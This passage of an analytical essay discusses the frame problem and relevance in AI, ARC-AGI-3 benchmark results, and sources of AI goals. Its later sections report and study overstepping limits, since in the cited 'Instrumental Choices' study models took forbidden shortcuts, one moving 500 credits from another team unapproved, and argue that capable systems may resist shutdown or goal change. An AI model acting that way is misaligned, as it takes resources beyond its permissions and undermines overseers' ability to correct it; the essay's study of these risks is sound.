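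Minsky and Roger Schank tried to give programs the ability to judge what matters by using stereotypes of familiar situations, which specified what to expect and therefore what to pay attention to. These programs coped when events followed the stereotype but recovered badly when they didn't, and a designer then had to add the missing case by hand. Dennett had no solution, but he insisted that everyone faces the problem, not just AI. People know trillions of things, including that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and can still make a sandwich at midnight. They also start moving pianos and discover halfway up the stairs an obstacle they could have foreseen. So however people handle the frame problem, their method is fast and useful but sometimes fails.

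### Fodor on why anything might be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was more pessimistic. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) contrasts thinking with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Vision therefore seems to use only part of what a person knows. Fodor calls such a process *encapsulated*. He argues that thinking has no such limit, and that the more advanced it is, the more it combines information from seemingly unrelated subjects.

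Fodor divided the point into two parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. Belief formation is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person believes could in principle count for or against a new belief. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on which overall set is simplest. The office assistant faces both difficulties. A public holiday in the supplier's country might affect whether the price holds until Friday, although holidays seem unrelated to purchasing. To judge whether the approval is missing or filed somewhere else, the assistant has to work out which explanation best fits all the information it has.

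Fodor thought that ordinary computation could not capture how people judge relevance and simplicity. In his view, a program manipulates symbols according to their local properties, such as how they are built from simpler symbols. Relevance and simplicity are not local, because they depend on what else a person believes. The same sentence about a holiday can be decisive in one set of beliefs and useless in another. Fodor still regarded computation as the best available theory of much of the mind, but he doubted that it could explain how people decide what to believe.

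Search engines are fast despite having access to everything, but that doesn't necessarily refute him. Someone who types "banana" and "mandolin" gets every page that contains both words, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. That person has already decided that the words are worth looking up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry locates the mystery in that decision. The results from PROBE fit this view. Models that had every document in their input identified a fair share of the hidden problems, while agents that had to write their own search queries identified almost none.

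The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a better reply in *So How Does the Mind Work*. He objects that Fodor models ordinary thinking on science, where remote facts are sometimes connected. Scientific communities made those connections over millennia, and one person's common sense achieves far less. The gap between people and computational models may therefore be an illusion. Fodor's answer to appeals to human limitations was that if people consider only some of what they know, something must still determine which part, which is the original question.

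Fodor is right that a theory of thinking would have to answer this question, but a useful machine only needs shortcuts that work often enough. Evolution or training could produce such shortcuts even if nobody can state them.

### What language models change

Language models do not store their knowledge as a list of sentences, so nobody has to write frame axioms for them or make them check their beliefs one at a time. Dennett's robots got into trouble largely because they stored their knowledge that way. According to the Encyclopedia entry, much of the frame problem's philosophical importance comes from the assumption that thinking consists of computing with sentence-like representations, although some philosophers argue that neural networks face the problem too.

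Most language models today are *transformers*, a type of neural network. For each token it processes, a transformer assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much information it takes from each. These weights depend on the rest of the input, so the same sentence about a holiday can have a large effect in one context and almost none in another. This at least partly answers Fodor, because the influence of one piece of information depends on many others. The model also does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't get stuck like R2D1 before producing one. However, many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raises the problem of when to stop. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem".

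*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that these models translate with sensitivity to context and explain jokes, including what makes some pictures funny, though with notable limitations. Researchers have retired the Winograd schema challenge, a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Jokes are a particularly good test of relevance because they often depend on a connection between normally unrelated things. For decades, people could argue that rule-following machines would never manage conversation or humour, but that argument is now much harder to make.

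Yet models have a practical version of the frame problem. In PROBE, adding irrelevant documents made even the strongest models worse at finding the evidence, which resembles R1D1's trouble in a milder form. Engländer and colleagues' agents came across complete solutions to their tasks and usually carried on without using them. This is more like R1's failure to act on crucial information it already had.

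The philosopher Lisa Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, expected computers to have this kind of trouble. She argues that people respond to what things mean, while computers respond only to the form of the symbols that represent those things. Her example is the rule that you should bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation might come by email or in conversation, in any number of wordings, and the gift could be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The invitations have no distinctive physical form in common, and neither do the gifts, so she thinks a system that works only on form can match intelligent agents only in specialised and restricted circumstances.

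Miracchi wrote before chatbots made language models familiar to the public. These models can now recognise a dinner invitation in most wordings a person would use, and suggest a suitable gift. This counts against her claim that formal systems will be narrow, though it doesn't show that the models respond to meaning in her sense. She does expect that researchers could build artificial agents that use relevant information intelligently, if they study how computation, a body and an environment produce this ability together.

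Language models therefore avoid the logical frame problem and partly solve the practical one. They do less to answer Dennett's original question of how it is possible to find the right knowledge in time. A trained model's method is spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can fully interpret. Engineers can build a system that often picks out what matters, but they can't explain how it does so, much as people can't explain how they do it themselves.

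### The argument from living organization

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that better models of this kind will never be enough. Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, had made a related argument with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman in 2022, and bases his case on how living things are organised. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Living things face a large world, in which most problems are ill-defined and some can't be defined at all.
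2. No complete set of formal rules can turn such situations into well-defined problems.
3. Things matter to living things because they must keep producing and maintaining themselves.
4. An algorithm has no such need, and it works with goals, data and a frame that people have fixed for it.

Jaeger concludes that algorithms can imitate general intelligence but not achieve it. He thinks algorithms lack the ability to pick out what matters in an ill-defined situation, an ability he and others call *relevance realization*.

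Jaeger takes the contrast between large and small worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a chess game, all the information is explicit and the problem is well defined. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, so even finding the right problem is hard. Jaeger thinks that an algorithm's "model of the world is its world," and that this world is always a small one, made up of the algorithm's instructions, its computing environment and its properly formatted data.

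But data can have a well-defined format without describing a well-defined problem. The office assistant receives its messages as a sequence of tokens in a standard format. That format doesn't identify the missing approval as a problem, or show whether the colleague who reported the call remembered it correctly. A person's eyes also send the brain fairly uniform signals, but that doesn't mean people live in a small world. Agents now also search the web and run software, where their actions change what they see next. Their designers can't list in advance every situation they will meet.

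This reply does not show that agents cope well in a large world. The harness still limits what an agent can see and do, and a test with known answers captures only part of the difficulty. But Jaeger needs to show that algorithms are by nature confined to small worlds, and the way a computer formats its data does not show this.

Jaeger lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence, and thinks only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be properly formalised. The other four are using common sense, setting and adjusting goals, dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations, and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks no general formal definition could capture common sense, for example, because it depends on the situation of a living, social organism.

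Jaeger may well be right that nobody can write down the rules of common sense, and the failure of hand-written stereotypes in the 1970s and 1980s supports him. But developers don't write such rules for a language model, which learns from human text. That text is full of judgements about relevance. Someone who writes to a colleague about a late order mentions the deadline but not the colour of the office walls, and a model that learns to predict many such messages will learn something about what people choose to mention. The model still runs on exact rules, but those rules describe how to process numbers and don't define relevance. Jaeger infers that no formal system could judge relevance because relevance has no formal definition, but that does not follow.

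Learning from text has its own limits, because people rarely write down what is too obvious to mention, and nobody has written about a truly new situation. Jaeger would add that the patterns a model finds were already in its data, however well hidden, and have no meaning for it beyond their relations to one another. If so, models should do worst in situations that differ greatly from anything in their training. Researchers can test this, and the results could differ between models.

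In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue that living things do nothing that a computer could not, in principle, reproduce. The behaviour of a simple organism such as a bacterium, they write, depends entirely on its state and the natural forces acting on it. In that sense it follows rules just as a program does. If following rules prevented a program from having meanings of its own, it would prevent a bacterium from having them too. They extend the argument to people, citing theories that explain the human brain in purely mechanical terms.

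Their reply does not quite prove that a computer could do everything an organism does. A process can obey physical laws without any computer being able to calculate it exactly. Jaeger accepts that living things are made of ordinary chemical elements. He says the difference is in how they are organised, so showing that bacteria and programs both follow rules does not answer him. But the reply does mean that anyone who thinks judging relevance is beyond computation has to identify the step that a computer can't even approximate. Jaeger's case rests on ambiguity, common sense and setting goals. These are hard to define, but that does not show that any of them is uncomputable.

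**Why things matter to an organism.** A living cell makes its own proteins, fats and nucleic acids. It maintains the internal conditions these components need to fold and join together, and it controls what passes through its membrane. Biologists call this self-production *autopoiesis*. Jaeger thinks it gives every organism a first goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to keep itself going. An organism can pursue this goal without thought. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison is already distinguishing what is good for it from what is bad.

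One response is to give machines needs. A robot could be built so that it must recharge its battery or stop working, and some programs compute rewards from their own learning. Jaeger would not accept the robot as equivalent to a cell, because it does not make its own parts. Someone can also recharge it after a month in a cupboard, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself soon falls apart. He allows that artificial life may be possible, and predicts that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. His argument therefore applies to algorithms running on computers, not to everything people might build.

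Botelho and colleagues take a different approach, using a software agent that starts with no information about its own goals. The agent receives descriptions of its surroundings and actions, for instance that block A is on block B or that it has just moved A. By observing itself, it learns which final state its behaviour seems to aim at, what each action requires and changes, and which facts have to come before others. It can then represent how an action contributed to a goal. The researchers call this a *cold first-person meaning*: the agent has information about why something is important to it, whether or not it feels anything.

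This is a clear example of functional awareness, and it weakens the claim that any meaning in a program's behaviour exists only in an observer's mind. But the researchers say that a system may represent itself as having goals even if it has none. The agent could represent itself as trying to build a tower of blocks even if something else causes its behaviour and it loses nothing when the tower falls. So Botelho and colleagues do not give the agent the kind of stake that Jaeger thinks is essential.

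Jaeger also argues that an algorithm can't switch frames because it has only one, made up of all the distinctions in its program and data. He writes that everything and nothing is relevant at once within that frame.

"Frame" could mean the system's whole means of representing things, or one way of understanding a particular problem. A language model's means of representation may well stay fixed after training, but it can still describe the same problem as a late order or as an unrecorded approval. People, too, can see a problem differently while keeping the same brain. Jaeger could respond that every description available to the model was somehow implicit in its training. That may be true, but it leaves room for a huge number of combinations that nobody has written down, and it doesn't show how many of them would be good.

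### Judging well and having something at stake

Jaeger's paper supports the conclusions that machines can't judge relevance well in an open world and that nothing is relevant to a machine for its own sake. These conclusions need separate arguments. Jaeger connects them by arguing that a system without a drive to preserve itself has no agency, and that without agency it has no true general intelligence.

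Dennett's first robot, R1, shows that having something at stake is not enough for good judgement. R1's only task was to look after itself, and it needed its battery to survive, yet it pulled the bomb out of the room along with the battery. People also often judge well with nothing to gain or lose, as when an accountant works out which of a client's receipts matter for a tax claim. The accountant is a living person with needs, so this does not prove that a system without needs could do the same. But the relevance of the receipts depends on the tax rules and the client's interests, not on the accountant's own survival.

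Barandiaran and Almendros agree with much of Jaeger's view of what language models are, but they reject the idea that such models are therefore unimportant or incapable. They argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent because its own activity does not produce or maintain it, and because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They also think it is largely not the source of its interactions with its surroundings. In their view, a language model has no purposes but can take part in tasks whose structure comes from human purposes. They call it a "library-that-talks" and warn that people who dismiss the models as mere statistics will underestimate both their risks and their benefits.

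This distinction determines how much of the office assistant's work Jaeger's argument would rule out. The missing approval matters to the manager, the supplier and the company. To find it, the assistant has to judge what is relevant to them, which it could do even if nothing were relevant to the assistant itself. A self-chosen project is different because the assistant has to supply the standard for what is worth doing. If Jaeger is right about self-maintenance, an algorithm could not have such a project in the full sense, although it might still behave as if it had one.

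Jaeger could reply that a system with nothing at stake will also judge badly for other people, at least in unfamiliar situations, because it has never had to care which mistakes are fatal. This is possible, but the failures described so far don't establish it, because limited training and poor search tools could also explain them. To support his claim, researchers would need to find mistakes that persist even when a system has adequate information, tools and training, but become rarer when it has to maintain itself.

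## Working out the goal when no instructions are given

If a language model can only recombine patterns from its training, it should do worst in situations unlike anything it has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for general intelligence, introduced 135 small video games meant to create such situations. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. The office assistant similarly has to work out its goal when it has no instructions.

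### Four steps in one game

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and tried not to copy existing games. Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

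A model receives the grid as text and a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt instructs the model to reply with its next action but doesn't explain what winning involves. It is therefore a kind of standing instruction to work out the goal.

ARC Prize divides the player's work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. One public game, cd82, has a bucket, some paint and a pattern in the top-left corner of the screen.

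*Exploration* means acting in order to get information. The player tries the keys and finds that one rotates the bucket and another applies paint.

*Modelling* means turning these observations into rules that predict what happens next. In cd82, for example, the direction the bucket faces determines where the paint goes.

*Goal-setting* means identifying a state worth reaching. Nothing labels the pattern in the corner as a target, so the player has to guess that the aim is to recreate it, and can confirm the guess only by completing a level.

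*Planning and execution* means choosing the rotations and dips that will recreate the pattern, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens.

The score depends only on the levels a player completes and the actions it uses, so it doesn't show which step went wrong.

### How extra actions lower a score

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model uses on a level, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median for people who completed that level on their first try. The score for the level is

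S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the average. Because the ratio of human actions to model actions is squared, a model that uses twice as many actions as people scores 25% for the level. One that used ten times as many would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number.

Later levels are harder and count more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

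Suppose people need 20 actions for each level of such a game. A model completes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 25 and level 3 in 40, and then gets stuck on level 4. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0 and 0, so it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25)/15 for the game, or about 20%. If it had used 20 actions on each of the three levels it completed, it would have scored 40%.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games in which at least two of them completed every level. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%.

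### What failure looked like

In March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A model that completed only the first level of each five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7% (1/15). The models were therefore failing almost from the start, even though the designers deliberately made the first levels easy.

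To find out why, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. By its fourth action in cd82, Claude had found the key that rotates the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen what the paint key did. It never connected these discoveries to the pattern in the corner, and scored 0%.

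In another game, cn04, Claude correctly worked out that it should rotate a shape and then place it, but it got the goal wrong. It tried to make whole shapes overlap and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress. A player who makes this kind of mistake can become very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game that required combining keys as if it were *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in *Breakout*.

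Winning a level could mislead a model, because the success signal was the same whether or not the model understood the game. In the game ka59, Claude completed level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Claude now believed that it should click on each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail differently. Claude settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to them. Other AI models first read the replays, and people then checked the findings. The findings about GPT-5.5 are less certain because its reasoning wasn't available from the scored runs, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that encouraged the model to explain itself.

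### The rise to 62.7%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly from July to September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores come from 55 unpublished games, which makes them much better evidence than scores on the 25 public ones. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a less extreme example, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what has happened, and uses it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude models, but ARC Prize has not verified the result.

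A developer could still raise a model's scores on the unpublished games by generating thousands of similar games and training the model on them, which would make the unpublished ones less unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. This time it made the unpublished games quite different from the public ones. That reduces the risk, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can't inspect the training data.

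The replays suggest that GPT-6 Astra was working out rules as it played. It kept notes in a shorthand that it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One note lists the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying (nothing) and the direction it is facing (west).

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls the *Standard harness* and 99.9% on the same games with the *Provider Adapter harness*. The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember.

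A model like Astra writes out private reasoning before it replies. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after each action and carries forward only the notes that the model puts in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces the earlier material with a shorter summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that this kind of memory matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company preserved the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded that reasoning and also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its earlier actions too. With the new settings, it spent less time thinking before each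 action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. With the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 38.6% at the medium one. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. One likely explanation is that Astra used much of its effort under the Standard harness to recover conclusions it had already reached.

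This also complicates the earlier diagnosis that GPT-5.5 was unable to commit to a theory. A model that loses its reasoning after every action may well keep returning to ideas it has already considered, so forgetting may explain some of that behavior.

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Neither harness gives the model the rules or the goal.

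Critics saw the higher score as inflated. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers pointed out that it depended on proprietary software that rival developers couldn't use. That is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score, but a weaker reason to doubt that Astra can infer a hidden goal, because remembering one's own reasoning is not outside help. The Provider Adapter score is probably more informative about what an assistant could do in an office, where there would be little reason to make it forget its thoughts after every action.

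Later results show the same gap at another company. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) is a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table gives the scores it reports alongside those of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
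| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

A team called Tufa Labs also won ARC Prize's separate competition for this test, with a score of 72.56%. Competition systems are built specifically for these games, so that score is less relevant to whether a general assistant could infer a goal.

### Comparison with people

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the strongest models figure out how a game works, they usually complete it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even once they could solve the games.

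The median that Astra beat includes only people who completed the level. But thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score, while ARC Prize asked people to finish a game within about 20 minutes. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of a new game than people did, but its run cost about $17,300, or roughly $315 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted, before bonuses.

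OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. If the estimate is right, Astra's Standard score of 62.7% may be above the average person's, even though the harness made it forget.

### From hidden goals to unassigned problems

GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can discover an objective that nobody has described to it. Luck is an unlikely explanation because, apart from some easy opening levels, the designers rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. A more systematic search could do better, and the winner of an early trial competition scored 12.58% with a program that learned which actions would change the screen. But Astra used far fewer actions than such a search does.

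In some ways, inferring a game's goal is still much easier than working out what a company needs. Every game has an objective, and the model is told in its prompt that it can win. The designers also reworked or dropped games that too few people could solve, which removed goals that were too obscure. In an office, there may be nothing wrong, or people may want incompatible things. The purchasing department might have deliberately left the budget approval unrecorded because it is negotiating with a cheaper supplier. An assistant would then have to decide whose goal to pursue, which it never has to do in cd82.

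The player also learns when it has guessed the goal correctly, because reaching the objective brings up the next level, where it can usually build on what it has learned. If the office assistant sends the finance director a reminder, it may never find out whether the reminder helped or only annoyed someone. The games' rules are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can test a theory by trying it, and many mistakes waste only a few actions. In the office, a supplier might respond to the same message differently next week, and the assistant can't take back a message that has offended somebody.

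The office is easier in one respect, because the assistant can read what people write and knows a lot about what they usually want, whereas the games are designed to exclude language and cultural knowledge. A model that does well in the games could therefore do better or worse in an office, and we can't predict which from the score alone.

ARC Prize is also cautious about the result. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says the test has a "tightly bounded scope and format" with "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world." Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

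The games reward finding the goal that the designers set, so ARC Prize overstates what they test when it writes elsewhere that they reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear." A player in cd82 who ignored the pattern in the corner and painted a more interesting one would score zero.

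## Where goals of its own could come from

To choose its own project, a system would need a goal that nobody had set for it, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 have goals that their designers set and the system has to discover. It might adopt such a goal as a means to complete a task that a person assigned. Its designers might reward it for learning and let it choose what to learn. Or training on hard tasks might give it a general tendency to pursue goals, which could continue when it has no task.

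### Subgoals that nobody listed

Suppose the company tells the office assistant to make sure the supplier's order arrives. The assistant has to get the approval on record, which means reaching the finance director. Nobody listed these subgoals, and they matter only for this order. Other subgoals, such as staying switched on, would help with almost any assignment, because the assistant can't chase an order, book a meeting or translate a contract if someone shuts it down.

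The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will therefore share certain tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and philosophers now call it *instrumental convergence*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable system chooses actions that it expects to further its goal.
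2. Staying in operation, keeping the same goal and having more resources all help with almost any goal.
3. Capable systems with very different goals will therefore tend to seek these things, unless something counteracts the tendency.

Keeping the same goal is on the list because a system whose goal changes will act differently later. If the company replaces the assistant's goal with cutting costs, the assistant will stop chasing the order and may even cancel it. That would be a setback for its present goal, so the assistant has a reason to resist the change. The argument doesn't require the system to fear death or to have a harmful goal. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro applies his conclusion to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those his audience had been discussing at the conference.

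The argument is less convincing for small tasks than for large ones. More resources may help, but getting them takes time and effort. An assistant with one meeting to book gains nothing from a second server, and looking for one would only delay the booking. By contrast, Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search.

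A goal can also include limits, such as staying within a budget and stopping when told. Omohundro allows for this, because he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. The disagreement is then about how hard the drives are to counteract, which his argument doesn't settle. Other critics expect intelligence itself to help counteract them. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, whereas Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

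Language models also may not choose actions this way. A model might keep a server running because its instructions were ambiguous, or because people in its training text usually do so. To find out whether a model takes an action because it is useful, researchers have to vary how useful the action is and keep everything else the same.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this with seven simulated workplace tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbid. In one, a cloud service's budget is running out, and the agent has to keep the service from slowing down as a result. It can reduce the load or request more money, or it can take credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, for 1,680 runs in all, and the models took the shortcut in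 86 of them (5.1%).

When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 of 210. In two other versions the rules permitted the shortcut, and models used it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, so the shortcut's usefulness seems to matter more than urgent wording.

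Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

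Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users, and they don't think their results confirm instrumental convergence. Confirming it would require showing that models seek the same things across many different final goals. The models they tested took other people's resources to finish tasks that people had assigned. Taking those resources was a subgoal with no purpose apart from the task. If the manager cancels the order, the assistant no longer has a reason to chase the approval or to keep itself running for the order's sake.

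### Rewarding a system for what it learns

Designers can also build a system to choose its own goals from the start. They usually use *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to get more reward. The reward normally comes from success at an assigned task. With *intrinsic motivation*, the system instead computes a reward from how much it learns or how surprising its observations are.

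Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) divide this research into two families in their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Some agents get a reward for what they learn about the world, for example when something happens that they failed to predict. Others get a reward for achieving goals they generated themselves. Colas and colleagues call this second family *autotelic*, from the Greek words for self and goal.

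To an autotelic agent, a goal is a pair (z, R). The description z identifies what the agent should bring about, such as a red block in the corner of a table. The function R measures whether it has succeeded, for instance by giving 1 if the block is within a centimetre of the corner and 0 otherwise. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It observes its situation and samples a goal from those it can represent.
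2. It tries to achieve the goal and records what happens.
3. It scores the attempt with R.
4. It uses the result to improve its behaviour and to change how often it will choose each goal.

An agent can learn from a failed attempt. If it tries to push a block to the corner of a table but pushes it to the middle, it can relabel the attempt as a successful example of pushing a block to the middle.

The choice of goals in the last step matters because practice is wasted on goals that are trivial or impossible. Many agents use *learning progress*, the change in how well the agent does at a goal. If S is the agent's success rate at goal i, then

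LPᵢ = |Sᵢ(now) − Sᵢ(before)|

and the agent can choose each goal with probability

pᵢ = LPᵢ / (LP₁ + LP₂ + … + LPₙ).

Suppose an agent is learning to handle blocks. The table shows its success rate on each goal before and after some practice, and the share of later attempts it spends on each goal. In the last column, the agent chooses goals by learning progress for 80% of its attempts and at random for the other 20%.

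| Goal | Before | Now | Learning progress | Share by progress | Share with 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 97% | 84% |
| Touch a block | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 3% | 9% |
| Stack two blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 7% |

If the agent chooses goals only by how fast it is improving at them, it spends nearly all its time on pushing, which it is learning fastest, and hardly any on touching, which it has almost mastered. It never tries stacking. This is sensible at first, but stacking may become possible once the agent can push blocks accurately. The agent can't discover this without trying, so its measured progress on stacking stays at zero. Random attempts solve this problem, provided that one eventually succeeds. The success rate then rises above zero, and the agent starts to spend part of its time on stacking.

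Choosing goals of medium difficulty can go wrong when success depends on luck. If a coin toss decides whether a goal is met, the agent will succeed half the time however much it practises, so the goal will always seem to be of medium difficulty. But the agent's learning progress on it, averaged over enough attempts, will be close to zero. The absolute value in the formula makes a fall in success count as much as a rise, which sends the agent back to skills it is losing.

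An agent like this directs much of its own activity, since nobody tells it to push blocks today and stack them tomorrow. But its designers chose the reward, and often the list of possible goals. Most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey can pick only goals that resemble outcomes they have already seen. One exception, IMAGINE, represents goals as sentences and recombines their parts. A system like this could, for example, combine "push the red block" and "lift the blue ball" to form "lift the red block", even if it had never seen anyone do that.

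Language models can put a far wider range of goals into words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that receives prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own task, and can pursue open-ended, multi-step projects. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes one that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. During an overnight session, it chose and carried out tasks without an explicit instruction, but it drew on built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. A policy also limited it to inspections, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance.

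Another weakness of learning progress as a source of goals is that it doesn't measure importance. An office assistant with this reward might spend the night getting better at formatting spreadsheets. Asking the finance director to confirm the approval takes one message and teaches the assistant nothing, so it would earn almost no reward. Colas and colleagues suggest placing such agents among people so the agents can learn to represent goals that people care about. That might make the goals more useful, but also less purely the agent's own.

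### Persistence as a by-product of training

Designers might also produce a system with goals of its own by accident. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is a natural result of training AI on harder and harder problems. Curing a disease might take years of work in which most ideas fail. A system that gives up at the first obstacle won't succeed, nor will one that waits to be told which experiment to run next. Training that rewards success will therefore favour persistence, planning and initiative.

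The page then compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them separate desires for hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends rather than a single overriding desire for descendants. Pursuing those things usually led to more descendants anyway. Once people became clever enough to invent birth control, they could satisfy many of their desires without having children. In the same way, training might leave a system with drives that helped it succeed in training but differ from what its developers wanted. The page cites OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as a sign that this has begun. Its developers had trained it to solve problems in general, yet it showed the same "driven" behaviour in a computer-security exercise.

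This is a reasonable account of why training would produce persistence, but it is less clear why the persistence would continue without a task. A good accountant may work late for a week to find an error in a client's books without wanting to audit strangers. Training could likewise produce a system that works tirelessly on whatever someone assigns and otherwise does nothing. The argument holds only if training favours a general drive over one limited to assigned tasks, but both would do equally well on those tasks.

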